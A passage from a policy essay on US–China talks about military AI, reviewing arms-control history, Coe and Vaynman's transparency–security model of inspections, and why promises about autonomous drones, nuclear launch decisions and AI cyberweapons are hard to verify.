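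Another argument against signing is that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. McGuire says that the capabilities of AI models double every four months. At that rate, they would double six times, or grow 64-fold, during two years of negotiations. This is a serious objection to a numerical cap on some property of a model, but it is much weaker against a rule about conduct, because "a person decides whether to launch" means the same thing whatever the software can do.

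American law also makes formal agreements difficult. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the nuclear test-ban treaty got fewer than half in 1999. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress before a president can commit the country to limit its armed forces in a militarily significant way. By contrast, whatever understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen took them about an hour.

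None of these arguments is a reason to be vague, because a text can be detailed without being binding. The SALT II treaty, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, set numerical limits on missiles and bombers. The Senate never voted on it, but both governments said they would respect the limits, and they broadly did until Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Bush's 1991 pledges were also political commitments, and they named the types of weapon he would withdraw.

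### The naval treaty and the biological convention

The R Street Institute bases its argument on two treaties. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, and Japan 315,000. According to the institute, the treaty seemed to work for about a decade. Then Japan withdrew in 1934 and built as it liked, while the others had planned their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted.

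The treaty had no inspectors, but the signatories could check most of what mattered through espionage and ordinary observation. A battleship took years to build, in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could locate. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman count the naval limits as the most successful attempt at arms control of the interwar years (*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2020). Counting ships was easier than checking their specifications. Italy built cruisers well over the permitted 10,000 tons, and the British confirmed this for one of them, the *Gorizia*, only when it put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

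Japan's exit was also slower than the institute's account suggests. The treaty required two years' notice, which Japan gave in December 1934, so the limits applied until the end of 1936. Japan laid down the *Yamato*, the first of its giant battleships, in November 1937. The American navy had not built up to its own treaty limits, and Congress did not authorize it to do so until 1934. Tight budgets, as well as the treaty, had held it back.

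The institute has a point about habits of planning. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to keep limits on the size of new battleships although Japan had walked out, but they included a clause that let them build bigger ships if an outsider did, and they used it in 1938. For about fourteen years, the naval rivals limited weapons that they could count, and they had two years' warning that the limits would end. The institute says that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, so the precedent is a poor guide to AI in either direction.

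The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 fits the institute's argument much better. It had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union was able to sign it and then secretly build one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the next year, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. A member of the convention may take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the outbreak had a military origin.

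The convention failed to stop a determined cheat, but it is less clear whether it put the honest parties at a disadvantage. Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the signing, without asking Moscow for anything in return. Without the convention, the United States would probably still have had no such weapons in 1975, and the Soviet Union might well have had the same programme. Nixon's decision was the kind of voluntary restraint that the institute prefers to treaties, and the Soviet Union didn't match it. The problem in both cases was that outsiders couldn't see into the laboratories. Leaving an agreement unsigned doesn't solve that problem, although it may stop people from assuming it has been solved.

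### What each side suspects

The bluntest American statement of distrust is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), by Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They write that Beijing wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that because China is behind in advanced models and chips, anything that slowed everyone else would help it catch up. They call international frameworks for governing AI "an attack vector" and want the United States to deny China the technology instead.

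They support this with China's conduct under trade agreements, Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show what Chinese leaders intend to do about AI, and the article cites no Chinese document that does. According to a footnote, an AI model wrote most of the middle section, which includes the argument that verification is nearly impossible.

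McGuire distrusts Beijing as much as Dodge and Hochberg do, but he thinks China is very unlikely to agree to any real limit, whereas they think it is eager to sign. Both views could be partly right, since Beijing speaks warmly of broad principles under the United Nations but has refused detailed arms control with Washington. Still, a government that planned to sign anything and then cheat would have little reason to hold out over the details.

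Chinese officials and scholars argue that American talk of safety helps to keep China down. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that China often declines to endorse "responsible" military practices because it regards responsibility as a politically charged idea with no objective meaning. Whoever defines the term can declare a rival irresponsible. McGuire reports that leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and say that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to Soviet decline.

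Xiao Qian, who helps to run Tsinghua's security centre, writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that Washington should stop viewing every aspect of AI governance through "technological containment", the attempt to hold back a rival's technology. In September she added that Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls. When Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's Commerce Ministry complained of "AI hegemonism". Xiao also faults her own government for never publishing an agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the Americans to propose most of it.

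The dispute over chips affects all of this. The United States requires licences to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, where companies depend heavily on American computing power. After the Geneva meeting in 2024, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it had taken "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. People who attended remember the Chinese delegation dismissing American worries about runaway AI as academic and turning quickly to export controls.

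Little had changed by November 2026. On the 16th the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that the rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day, in an interview carried by AsiaOne, Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

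Many American specialists, including Sheehan, want to keep chips out of the AI talks, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls for rejecting any "chips for safety" deal. From the American side, this position is hard to fault, because China would keep the chips even if it broke its safety promises. From Beijing's side, though, chips determine how much AI the PLA can run, so talks on military AI that exclude chips leave out the limit China already faces.

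The two sides also disagree about whether the controls work. McGuire says that they have slowed China materially and that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, concludes that American technology restrictions since 1989 have failed to slow China's progress. He cites analysts who think the restrictions sped it up by forcing China to rely on itself. He admits that nobody can observe how China would have done without them.

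### What the vagueness costs

The most immediate problem with vague wording is that the same words can permit different conduct. China has tended to count a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can supervise it or shut it off once it is running. Under that definition, a drone that chose and attacked its own targets would not be autonomous if it had an off switch. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. Both countries could field much the same drone, each believing that its own was under human control and that the other's was not. Diplomats have argued for years over what would make human control "meaningful", but the statements from Shenzhen don't draw on any of that work.

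If American intelligence discovered a Chinese headquarters where software ordered missile strikes on ships while officers only watched, Washington could protest that Xi had broken his word. Beijing could reply that he had promised to keep AI under human control, and that the officers could have stopped the software. Because no joint text exists, other governments would have to choose between Bessent's recollection and Xinhua's summary.

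A formal agreement can provide a shared standard and a place to raise complaints, though it would not provide a court that two nuclear powers would obey either. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials raised suspected breaches of their missile agreements in private. Some complaints led to an explanation or a change of practice, while others went on for years. The September dialogue could perhaps serve the same purpose one day, but officials would first need obligations to discuss.

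Political commitments also depend heavily on the people who make them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team in the winter of 2024–25 to continue the AI talks and found little interest. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has about two years left in office, while Xi has no term limit. Chinese officials therefore have reason to expect an American promise to be short-lived. They would have some reason to expect this even of a treaty, since Trump withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after six months' notice.

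Some people on each side think the talks themselves are a trap. Sullivan says that Beijing "naturally" sees any American proposal for limits that way. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes an American worry about a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by pleading that it is behind. The examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era talks on hacking, which many in Washington now believe disadvantaged American companies. Even at Anthropic, an AI company that favours diplomacy with China, some people fear that Beijing could use the talks to constrain American industry just as it pulls ahead.

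So far there is little evidence for these fears. The dialogue has not stopped Washington from tightening chip controls, and it has produced no limit on American AI. The Straits Times reported that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The talks may have taken up some officials' time and slightly reduced each government's credibility, which is a small loss if the channel ever prevents a misunderstanding.

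Another complaint is that the talks put off the real bargain. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports the view of Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, that Xi's aim in this year's summits was to prolong the talks. In the same article, Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says Beijing now prefers to deliver on its promises in stages, so that it still has something to withhold if Washington hardens its position. Both were speaking of the whole relationship, in which trade is more prominent than military AI, but an undefined promise about human control would fit the same approach.

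Delay appeals to a government that expects to be stronger later, and both governments can now expect that. McGuire puts the American lead in AI at eight months and thinks tighter export controls could stretch it to eighteen or twenty-four, which would make Beijing more willing to accept limits. He says Beijing believes it can close the gap. At least one of the two governments is wrong about who gains from waiting. Meanwhile, both militaries are building AI into their weapons and headquarters. Qi says AI is already used at many points in large systems of people and machines. The more such points there are, the more an inspector would have to see to check any limit the governments eventually agreed on.

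## Why states refuse the inspections a treaty would need

Suppose China promised that software would never order a missile strike, and let American inspectors into a headquarters to check. The inspectors would learn who gives the orders, but also where the commanders work, how orders reach the missile units and which links would be easiest to cut. China would therefore have a good reason to refuse the inspection even if it intended to keep its promise.

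In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider this the main obstacle to arms control in general. Their evidence comes from older weapons, but the problem they describe doesn't depend on the type of weapon.

### Why fear of cheating is not enough

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals who both arm would be better off if both held back, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They rarely agree to do so, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret.

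Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete because fear of cheating explains why a state demands inspections, but not why a rival with no plan to cheat would refuse them. A government can't prove its intentions are peaceful, but it can show what it is building by letting enough inspectors into enough places. With full access, the other side would notice cheating at once and could respond, so neither would have to trust the other.

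Their answer is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A team that searches a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. A workable deal therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring catches cheating often enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. The security requirement is that the monitoring side must not learn so much that it would rather use the knowledge than keep the deal. More access improves transparency but reduces security, which is the transparency–security trade-off. If one government needs more access than the other can safely give, they won't reach a deal.

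### The model

In Coe and Vaynman's model, country A monitors and country B may arm. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they dispute or takes a costly step, such as attacking or building up its own forces. Under a deal, A offers B a larger share as long as B doesn't arm. If A catches B arming, A stops offering the larger share.

Without inspections, A has only unilateral monitoring, such as satellites and spies. The deal then holds if

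δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The left side is what B risks by cheating for one period, and the right side is what it can hope to gain. The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | weight of the next period compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | chance that one period of secret work gives B the new weapon | 0.2 |
| τ | chance that A catches the work in a period when it hasn't yet succeeded | varies |
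| S | what the two sides together save by having a deal | 2 |
| k | what one period of secret work costs B | 0.1 |
| W | what B can expect once it has the weapon | 7 |
| V | what B can expect if the deal collapses before then | 2 |

The thing in dispute is worth 1 point a period, or 10 points in total when δ is 0.9. Without a deal, the two sides end up in a war or an arms race, from which A can expect 6 points and B 2. This wastes the other 2 points, so S is 2.

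With these numbers, the right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.8, and the left side is 0.36 + 1.44τ. If A has a 0.1 chance of catching secret work each period (τ = 0.1), the left side is about 0.5. B would then gain by cheating, and A can work this out, so A offers no deal. The deal becomes possible once τ reaches about 0.31.

A state has to monitor its rival more closely the faster the rival could arm and the more the weapon would change the balance of power. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a hundred-and-first bomb would change the balance less than a first one.

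B could raise A's chance of catching it cheating by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if the inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. Suppose B could build a decisive weapon in weeks and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of cheating the moment it began and would respond no more slowly than it would have without a deal. A would therefore be no worse off for having signed, and both sides would have saved money for as long as B complied.

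Real inspectors learn more than that, and what they learn may help A in a war. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet a further condition:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is what A could expect from starting a conflict while B was still open to inspection. The right side is the 10 points available. The left side is the sum of the 1 point for the current period, which A and B have already divided, what A could get by attacking, and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If this sum exceeds 10, no division of the points can keep both A and B in the deal.

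If A learns nothing useful from access, X stays at 6. A's part of the sum is then 5.4 and B's is 2.6, for a total of 9.0 including the current period, so a deal can satisfy this condition. If access raises A's prospects to 7.5, A's part rises to 6.75 and the total to 10.35. Any offer large enough to keep A in the deal would then leave B better off refusing access and arming. With these numbers, the deal fails once X passes about 7.1.

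Even below that limit, access makes the transparency requirement harder to meet. Suppose access raises A's prospects in a conflict to 7 points and cuts B's to 1.5. A then needs at least 7 points to stay in the deal, which leaves B at most 3 instead of 4. Because B has less to lose, the inspectors' chance of catching B must be at least 0.57 per period instead of 0.31.

The model also explains secrecy when there is no deal. B keeps outsiders away even if A already knows that B is arming, because openness would help A in a conflict. Refusing inspections is therefore weak evidence that a state is breaking a promise.

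The United States and China would each be both inspector and inspected. Coe and Vaynman model this case in their appendix and find that a deal fails if the trade-off between transparency and security is too severe for either side. They also assume that both sides know every value in the model, including how much the inspector would gain from access, which is a demanding assumption for two hostile governments.

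### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Spying alone was not enough, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the war. It kept concealing parts of that work, and most of its biological programme, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Thorough inspections would also have endangered Saddam himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and Saddam lived in them. Iraq's Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could have learned how to get past his bodyguards. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist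 Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger the inspectors posed to the regime.

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took its obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened.

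That conclusion is too strong. In the early 1990s Iraq was hiding weapons work, which gave it an ordinary reason to obstruct inspectors. When it let them return in November 2002, under threat of invasion, they searched one of the presidential palaces within about a week, but the United States still invaded the following March.

The Iraq case is more convincing as a warning about neutral inspectors. In principle, an international body could inspect a country's most secret sites and tell the other side only whether the country was complying. The UN teams in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, but a hostile intelligence service used them to gather intelligence.

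### Aircraft and armies between the world wars

The great powers signed a naval treaty but never agreed to similar limits on aircraft or armies, which were much harder to count than battleships. A factory that built airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave France a large supply of mechanics it could move into its air force in an emergency.

Inspections offered a way around this. Allied officers had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany had no choice but to accept because it had lost the war. Both the British and the French thought the supervision had worked, but they were partly wrong, since Germany began secretly training military pilots in the Soviet Union while the supervision was still going on.

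Britain refused to accept the same treatment because inspectors would discover its shortages. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which Britain could accept only as long as other countries didn't know. The navy's political head referred to "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain worried especially about France, which it had promised in the Locarno Treaty to help defend against a German attack. If French inspectors saw how low the stocks were, France would have reason to doubt that promise. The Americans feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

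Britain feared losing an ally's confidence, which doesn't quite fit the model, where the harm comes from a rival using what it has learned. The United States could have the same concern today, since Japan and other Asian countries rely on its protection. American officials might not want anyone to discover that an important military AI system worked badly, even if China could do little with the information.

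Coe and Vaynman found little support in the British and American records for another possible explanation of the interwar pattern, that governments tried to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

### The Cold War

American officials saw the problem as early as 1951, when a CIA report on disarmament proposals warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. The report recommended limits on what inspectors could see, even though only unrestricted inspections would force full Soviet disclosure.

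In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused the inspectors. American officials privately decided that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. In 1972 the two governments signed the first strategic arms limitation agreements (SALT I), which had no inspectors. By then satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers instead.

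Besides satellites, the missile balance had also changed. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1964, so a freeze would have locked in its disadvantage. By 1972 it had caught up, which gave it another reason to sign.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is better evidence, because the negotiators changed the proposed inspections. The missile launchers could move at night, so satellites weren't enough to monitor them. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and as a treaty came closer, American officials realized that they couldn't accept their own demand, because it would have let Soviet inspectors look for stealth technology in American factories. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because in theory the Soviets could have inspected Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA wanted to drop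 on-site inspections altogether.

One Soviet factory made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and had also made the SS-20, which it banned. The two missiles had the same first stage, so the solution depended on a small physical difference in their second stages. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the missile's closed container. Inspectors could then identify a banned missile while learning little about a permitted one. Both governments signed the treaty knowing that some violations might still escape notice.

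Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At an August 1986 Politburo meeting about forces in Europe, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would discover how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. They had come to believe that the armed forces wanted secrecy mainly to hide their incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass generals without much affecting the balance of power.

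The Soviet change is a difficulty for the theory because, although the technology had improved, much of the change came from different people judging the same risk. Coe and Vaynman measure the severity of the trade-off by what leaders believed about it, which makes it easy to conclude afterwards that leaders who signed a treaty must have thought the risk was small. They guard against this by citing discussions from before the signing, such as Akhromeev's objection.

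Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off is therefore hard to dismiss as rare, although the figure doesn't measure how much a deal could have saved if the trade-off hadn't existed.

### Why better sensors can make a deal harder

New monitoring technology catches more cheating, but Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that it can hinder arms control as well as help it, depending on where the equipment operates and who can tell what it collects.

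Small satellites should make agreements easier. They photograph a country from outside its borders whether or not it signs one, so signing exposes nothing new. Companies and universities owned most of the nearly 1,000 very small satellites in orbit in April 2021. A government can also publish a commercial picture to support an accusation without revealing how good its own spy satellites are.

Equipment that operates inside a country has to meet a harder test, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. The country under inspection needs to know what the equipment can collect and to see that it collects no more than the two sides agreed. Human inspectors meet this test only moderately well. Their hosts can decide where they walk, when they leave and whether they keep their notes, but can't stop them from looking around and remembering what they see. A fixed camera with an agreed resolution is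 safer. A drone is riskier than either, because it can change course to look at something else. Even piloted aircraft with agreed sensors caused suspicion under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly over each other's territory. Before the United States left the treaty in November 2020, critics complained that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure.

Vaynman expects AI to discourage states from accepting inspections more than other technologies do. An officer preparing for an inspection used to know roughly what to hide. If the other side's software can combine delivery times, electricity use and staff rosters with everything its spies have already gathered, the officer can no longer tell which details matter, and the safest course is to keep the inspectors out. The inspecting side could try to reassure him by showing how its software works, but that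 would reveal its own AI capabilities, and even its engineers may not be able to explain fully how the software reaches its conclusions.

In the model, such software raises both τ and X. A system that raised A's chance of catching secret work from 0.1 to 0.9 would easily meet the transparency requirement in the invented example. But if it also raised A's prospects in a conflict above 7.1, there would still be no deal.

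AI also helps a state that wants to hide something. Researchers have shown that a few stickers can make image-recognition software mistake a street sign for another object, and a state could try to disguise a tank the same way. It could also use AI to produce fake satellite images, which might delay a response for a few days even if analysts eventually identified them as fake.

Vaynman judged that, overall, AI would make agreements less likely. This was a forecast, since no arms-control agreement explicitly relied on AI for monitoring when she wrote. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2021, which weakens her complaint that such systems fail in strange ways but strengthens her argument about espionage, because inspectors with better software can learn more from the same inspection.

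### Who decides what is enough

A government that knew its exact chance of catching a cheat would still have to decide whether that chance was high enough. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over this question in the talks that led to the 1963 test-ban treaty.

Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban required visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. According to TIME's chronology of the talks, the United States suggested 20 visits a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. Moscow withdrew its offer the next year, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, returned to the idea in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, but would accept no more than two or three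 visits a year. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven.

The gap then narrowed further. A press report from April 1963, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the latest Western proposal at 30 visits over seven years, or just over four a year. But on 15 July Khrushchev told American and British envoys that he would permit no inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The envoys said they would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which would not require inspections.

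Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither three nor seven came from a seismologist. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year (an invented figure), one of them a nuclear test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Seven visits would give them a 14 percent chance of reaching the right site, and three would give them 6 percent. Experts could improve both figures by picking the most suspicious tremors first, but they couldn't tell a president whether 14 percent was enough. That depended on how much damage he thought one secret test could do and how much risk he would accept. Even Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

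In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied the American test-ban debates from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that the assumptions about verification that dominated American policy had made a stable agreement harder to reach. In her account, as Daley summarizes it, what counts as "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Scientists can measure the limits of instruments, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and some use the uncertainty for their own purposes. For example, it was possible to muffle a nuclear test in a large cavern. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavern and keep the test secret. Daley, who applies this history to AI, adds that espionage fears and political doubts can reinforce each other.

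Official standards leave plenty of room for such arguments. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* describes the closest thing the United States has had to a formal test, which the negotiator Paul Nitze set out in the 1980s. Under this test, verification is effective if the United States would detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. Two senators could accept this test and still disagree about which violations are significant and how much time a response would need.

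Some scholars, including Gallagher, see domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes over verification are so difficult only because inspections that detect cheating also reveal other information. In their view, hawks and doves mostly disagree about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If inspections revealed only cheating, both governments could accept as much inspection as the most suspicious hawk wanted, and the dispute would end.

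This is a good answer to a hawk who wants to be sure of catching cheats. It works less well on a hawk who opposes any limit on his own country's weapons and would ask for ten inspections as soon as Moscow accepted seven. It also doesn't address officials like Akhromeev, who had their own reputations to protect.

The 1963 talks support both explanations. The Americans would probably have learned little more about Soviet forces from four extra visits a year to the sites of tremors, so the argument over whether to allow three inspections or seven looks mainly political. But Khrushchev ended up offering none, and the Soviets had complained of spying for years. The resulting treaty covered the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict.

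A formal agreement between Washington and Beijing would face both problems. In the United States, two-thirds of senators would have to approve the treaty, including its inspections. In China, Xi and a small group around him would decide, and they have never said publicly what inspection of military AI, if any, they would accept.

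## What an inspector of military AI would have to see

Whether Xi or an American president could accept inspections of military AI depends on what the inspectors would need to see, and that depends on what the two countries had promised. The United States and China could, for example, promise each other that a person approves every strike by a certain type of drone, that no AI takes part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and that neither country holds a certain kind of AI cyberweapon. The Lima statement of 2024 is a looser version of the nuclear promise. Neither government has stated the other two so exactly.

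### What would count as evidence

An inspector could examine the drone, its missiles and cameras, its radio link and the operator's ground station, but could not tell from them whether the drone can attack on its own. The same drone can attack with or without an operator's command, depending only on its control software. The physicist Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to regard an inspection of that software as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one, they could load a modified version soon afterwards. He therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself.

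The drone promise also depends on procedure. An operator who has to decide on sixty targets an hour still approves every strike, but probably without much thought. A commander could raise the rate from six an hour to sixty with a single order.

An inspector examining how a nuclear launch is decided could see the silos, the launch officers' keys and the warning radars. But the launch officers only carry out a decision that leaders have made. Software could influence that decision much earlier, by classifying a radar track as a missile or by choosing which options a president sees first. The two governments would have to agree on where the decision begins, and the inspector would then have to trace everything that feeds into it.

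Inspection is becoming harder in the United States. Under a Pentagon plan called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, AI helps sort information from all the armed services. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command, control and communications, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). The core launch equipment may take years to replace, but an adviser could consult an AI model on an ordinary computer during a crisis, and no earlier inspection could rule that out.

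The cyberweapon consists of an AI model, the tools that let the model act on a network, and knowledge of flaws in the target's software, all of which could fit on a few disks. CFR's *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* points out that people can write malicious software almost anywhere, so a government would have to open all its networks to inspection. Even then, an official could delete the weapon before the inspectors arrived and restore it from a hidden copy afterward.

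The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Promise | Physical evidence | What depends on software | What depends on procedure | Time needed to change it after an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every strike by this drone | Aircraft, weapons, radio link, ground station | Whether the drone can fire without a command | How much time and information the operator has | Hours or days |
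| No AI takes part in the launch decision | Silos, keys, radars, communication lines | How warnings are sorted and options ranked | Whom leaders consult, and with what tools | Minutes for an adviser's tools, years for core equipment |
| We hold no AI cyberweapon of this kind | Almost none | Nearly everything | Who may order an attack | Minutes |

Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in one respect because, as Fujimoto and Benz note, their methods rest on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI offers no such signal, and according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), permitted and prohibited calculations in a data centre leave no physical traces that an inspector could use to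 tell them apart.

### Distinguishability and integration

Technologies other than software are also hard to inspect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why arms control works for some technologies and not for others.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions develop along different paths, where states deploy them, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating.

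Integration is how deeply a technology is built into other military and civilian activity. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. An inspector of a drone factory, for instance, might learn commercial secrets and details of many drones that the agreement doesn't cover. High integration therefore makes each inspection more dangerous to the country being inspected.

| | Low integration | High integration |
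|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspections reveal too much, but states can often do without them (warships) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need close inspections, but can tolerate them (nuclear fuel plants) | "Dead zone": states need close inspections and can't tolerate them (biotechnology since 1953, cyberweapons, drones since 2006) |

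Vaynman and Volpe tested this by listing every technology that states had used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24, but some changed over time, so they studied 29 episodes. They rated each episode as high or low on both properties, then used treaty texts and records of negotiations to see what had hindered a deal. Two episodes had neither problem, and both produced agreements. Five had both problems and fell in the dead zone, where the only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention. The other 22 had only one problem, and states often managed to limit those technologies by narrowing the deal or restricting the inspections.

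Long-range missiles moved from one category to another during the 1960s as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. To verify the missile freeze that Washington proposed in 1964, inspectors would have had to visit both military and space sites, and Moscow refused. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still stood on well-known launch pads. In a 1971 estimate, intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart. In earlier work, Vaynman and Coe credited satellites with making the 1972 agreement possible, but this account gives more weight to changes in the rockets. Both probably mattered, since the United States still needed satellites to photograph the silos.

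Biotechnology moved the other way as the civilian industry spread through the economy and inspections came to threaten more trade secrets. Dangerous microbes are too small to see, and much of the equipment that grows them also makes vaccines. Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because it had serious verification problems. That is reasonable if the theory is about verification, but the convention also shows that states will sometimes sign a ban they can't check.

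Their conclusion about AI is bleaker than their evidence requires. They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, where the obstacles to controls would be "insurmountable". But their data set leaves out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and stealth, and AI is mostly that kind of technology. They note that states have never signed agreements to limit the excluded technologies, but they also say that states had little to gain from doing so. The theory may well apply to AI, but the 29 episodes don't test whether it does.

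The three promises don't fit the grid neatly either, because each requires an inspector to tell permitted military conduct from forbidden. A drone carrying missiles is plainly military, but nobody can see whether it needs an operator's approval to fire, so permitted drones are hard to distinguish from forbidden ones. Drones are also highly integrated, which puts the drone promise in the dead zone. The cyberweapon promise belongs there too.

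The launch promise is harder to verify than the grid suggests. Nuclear weapons have few uses and are kept separate from other forces, which helps to explain why many countries admit inspectors to their civilian nuclear plants. But that separation only limits what inspectors learn about everything else. To check the launch promise, they would have to study how warnings reach a leader and how orders reach the missiles, and an enemy who understood both might be able to prevent retaliation.

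### Why showing a cyberweapon ruins it

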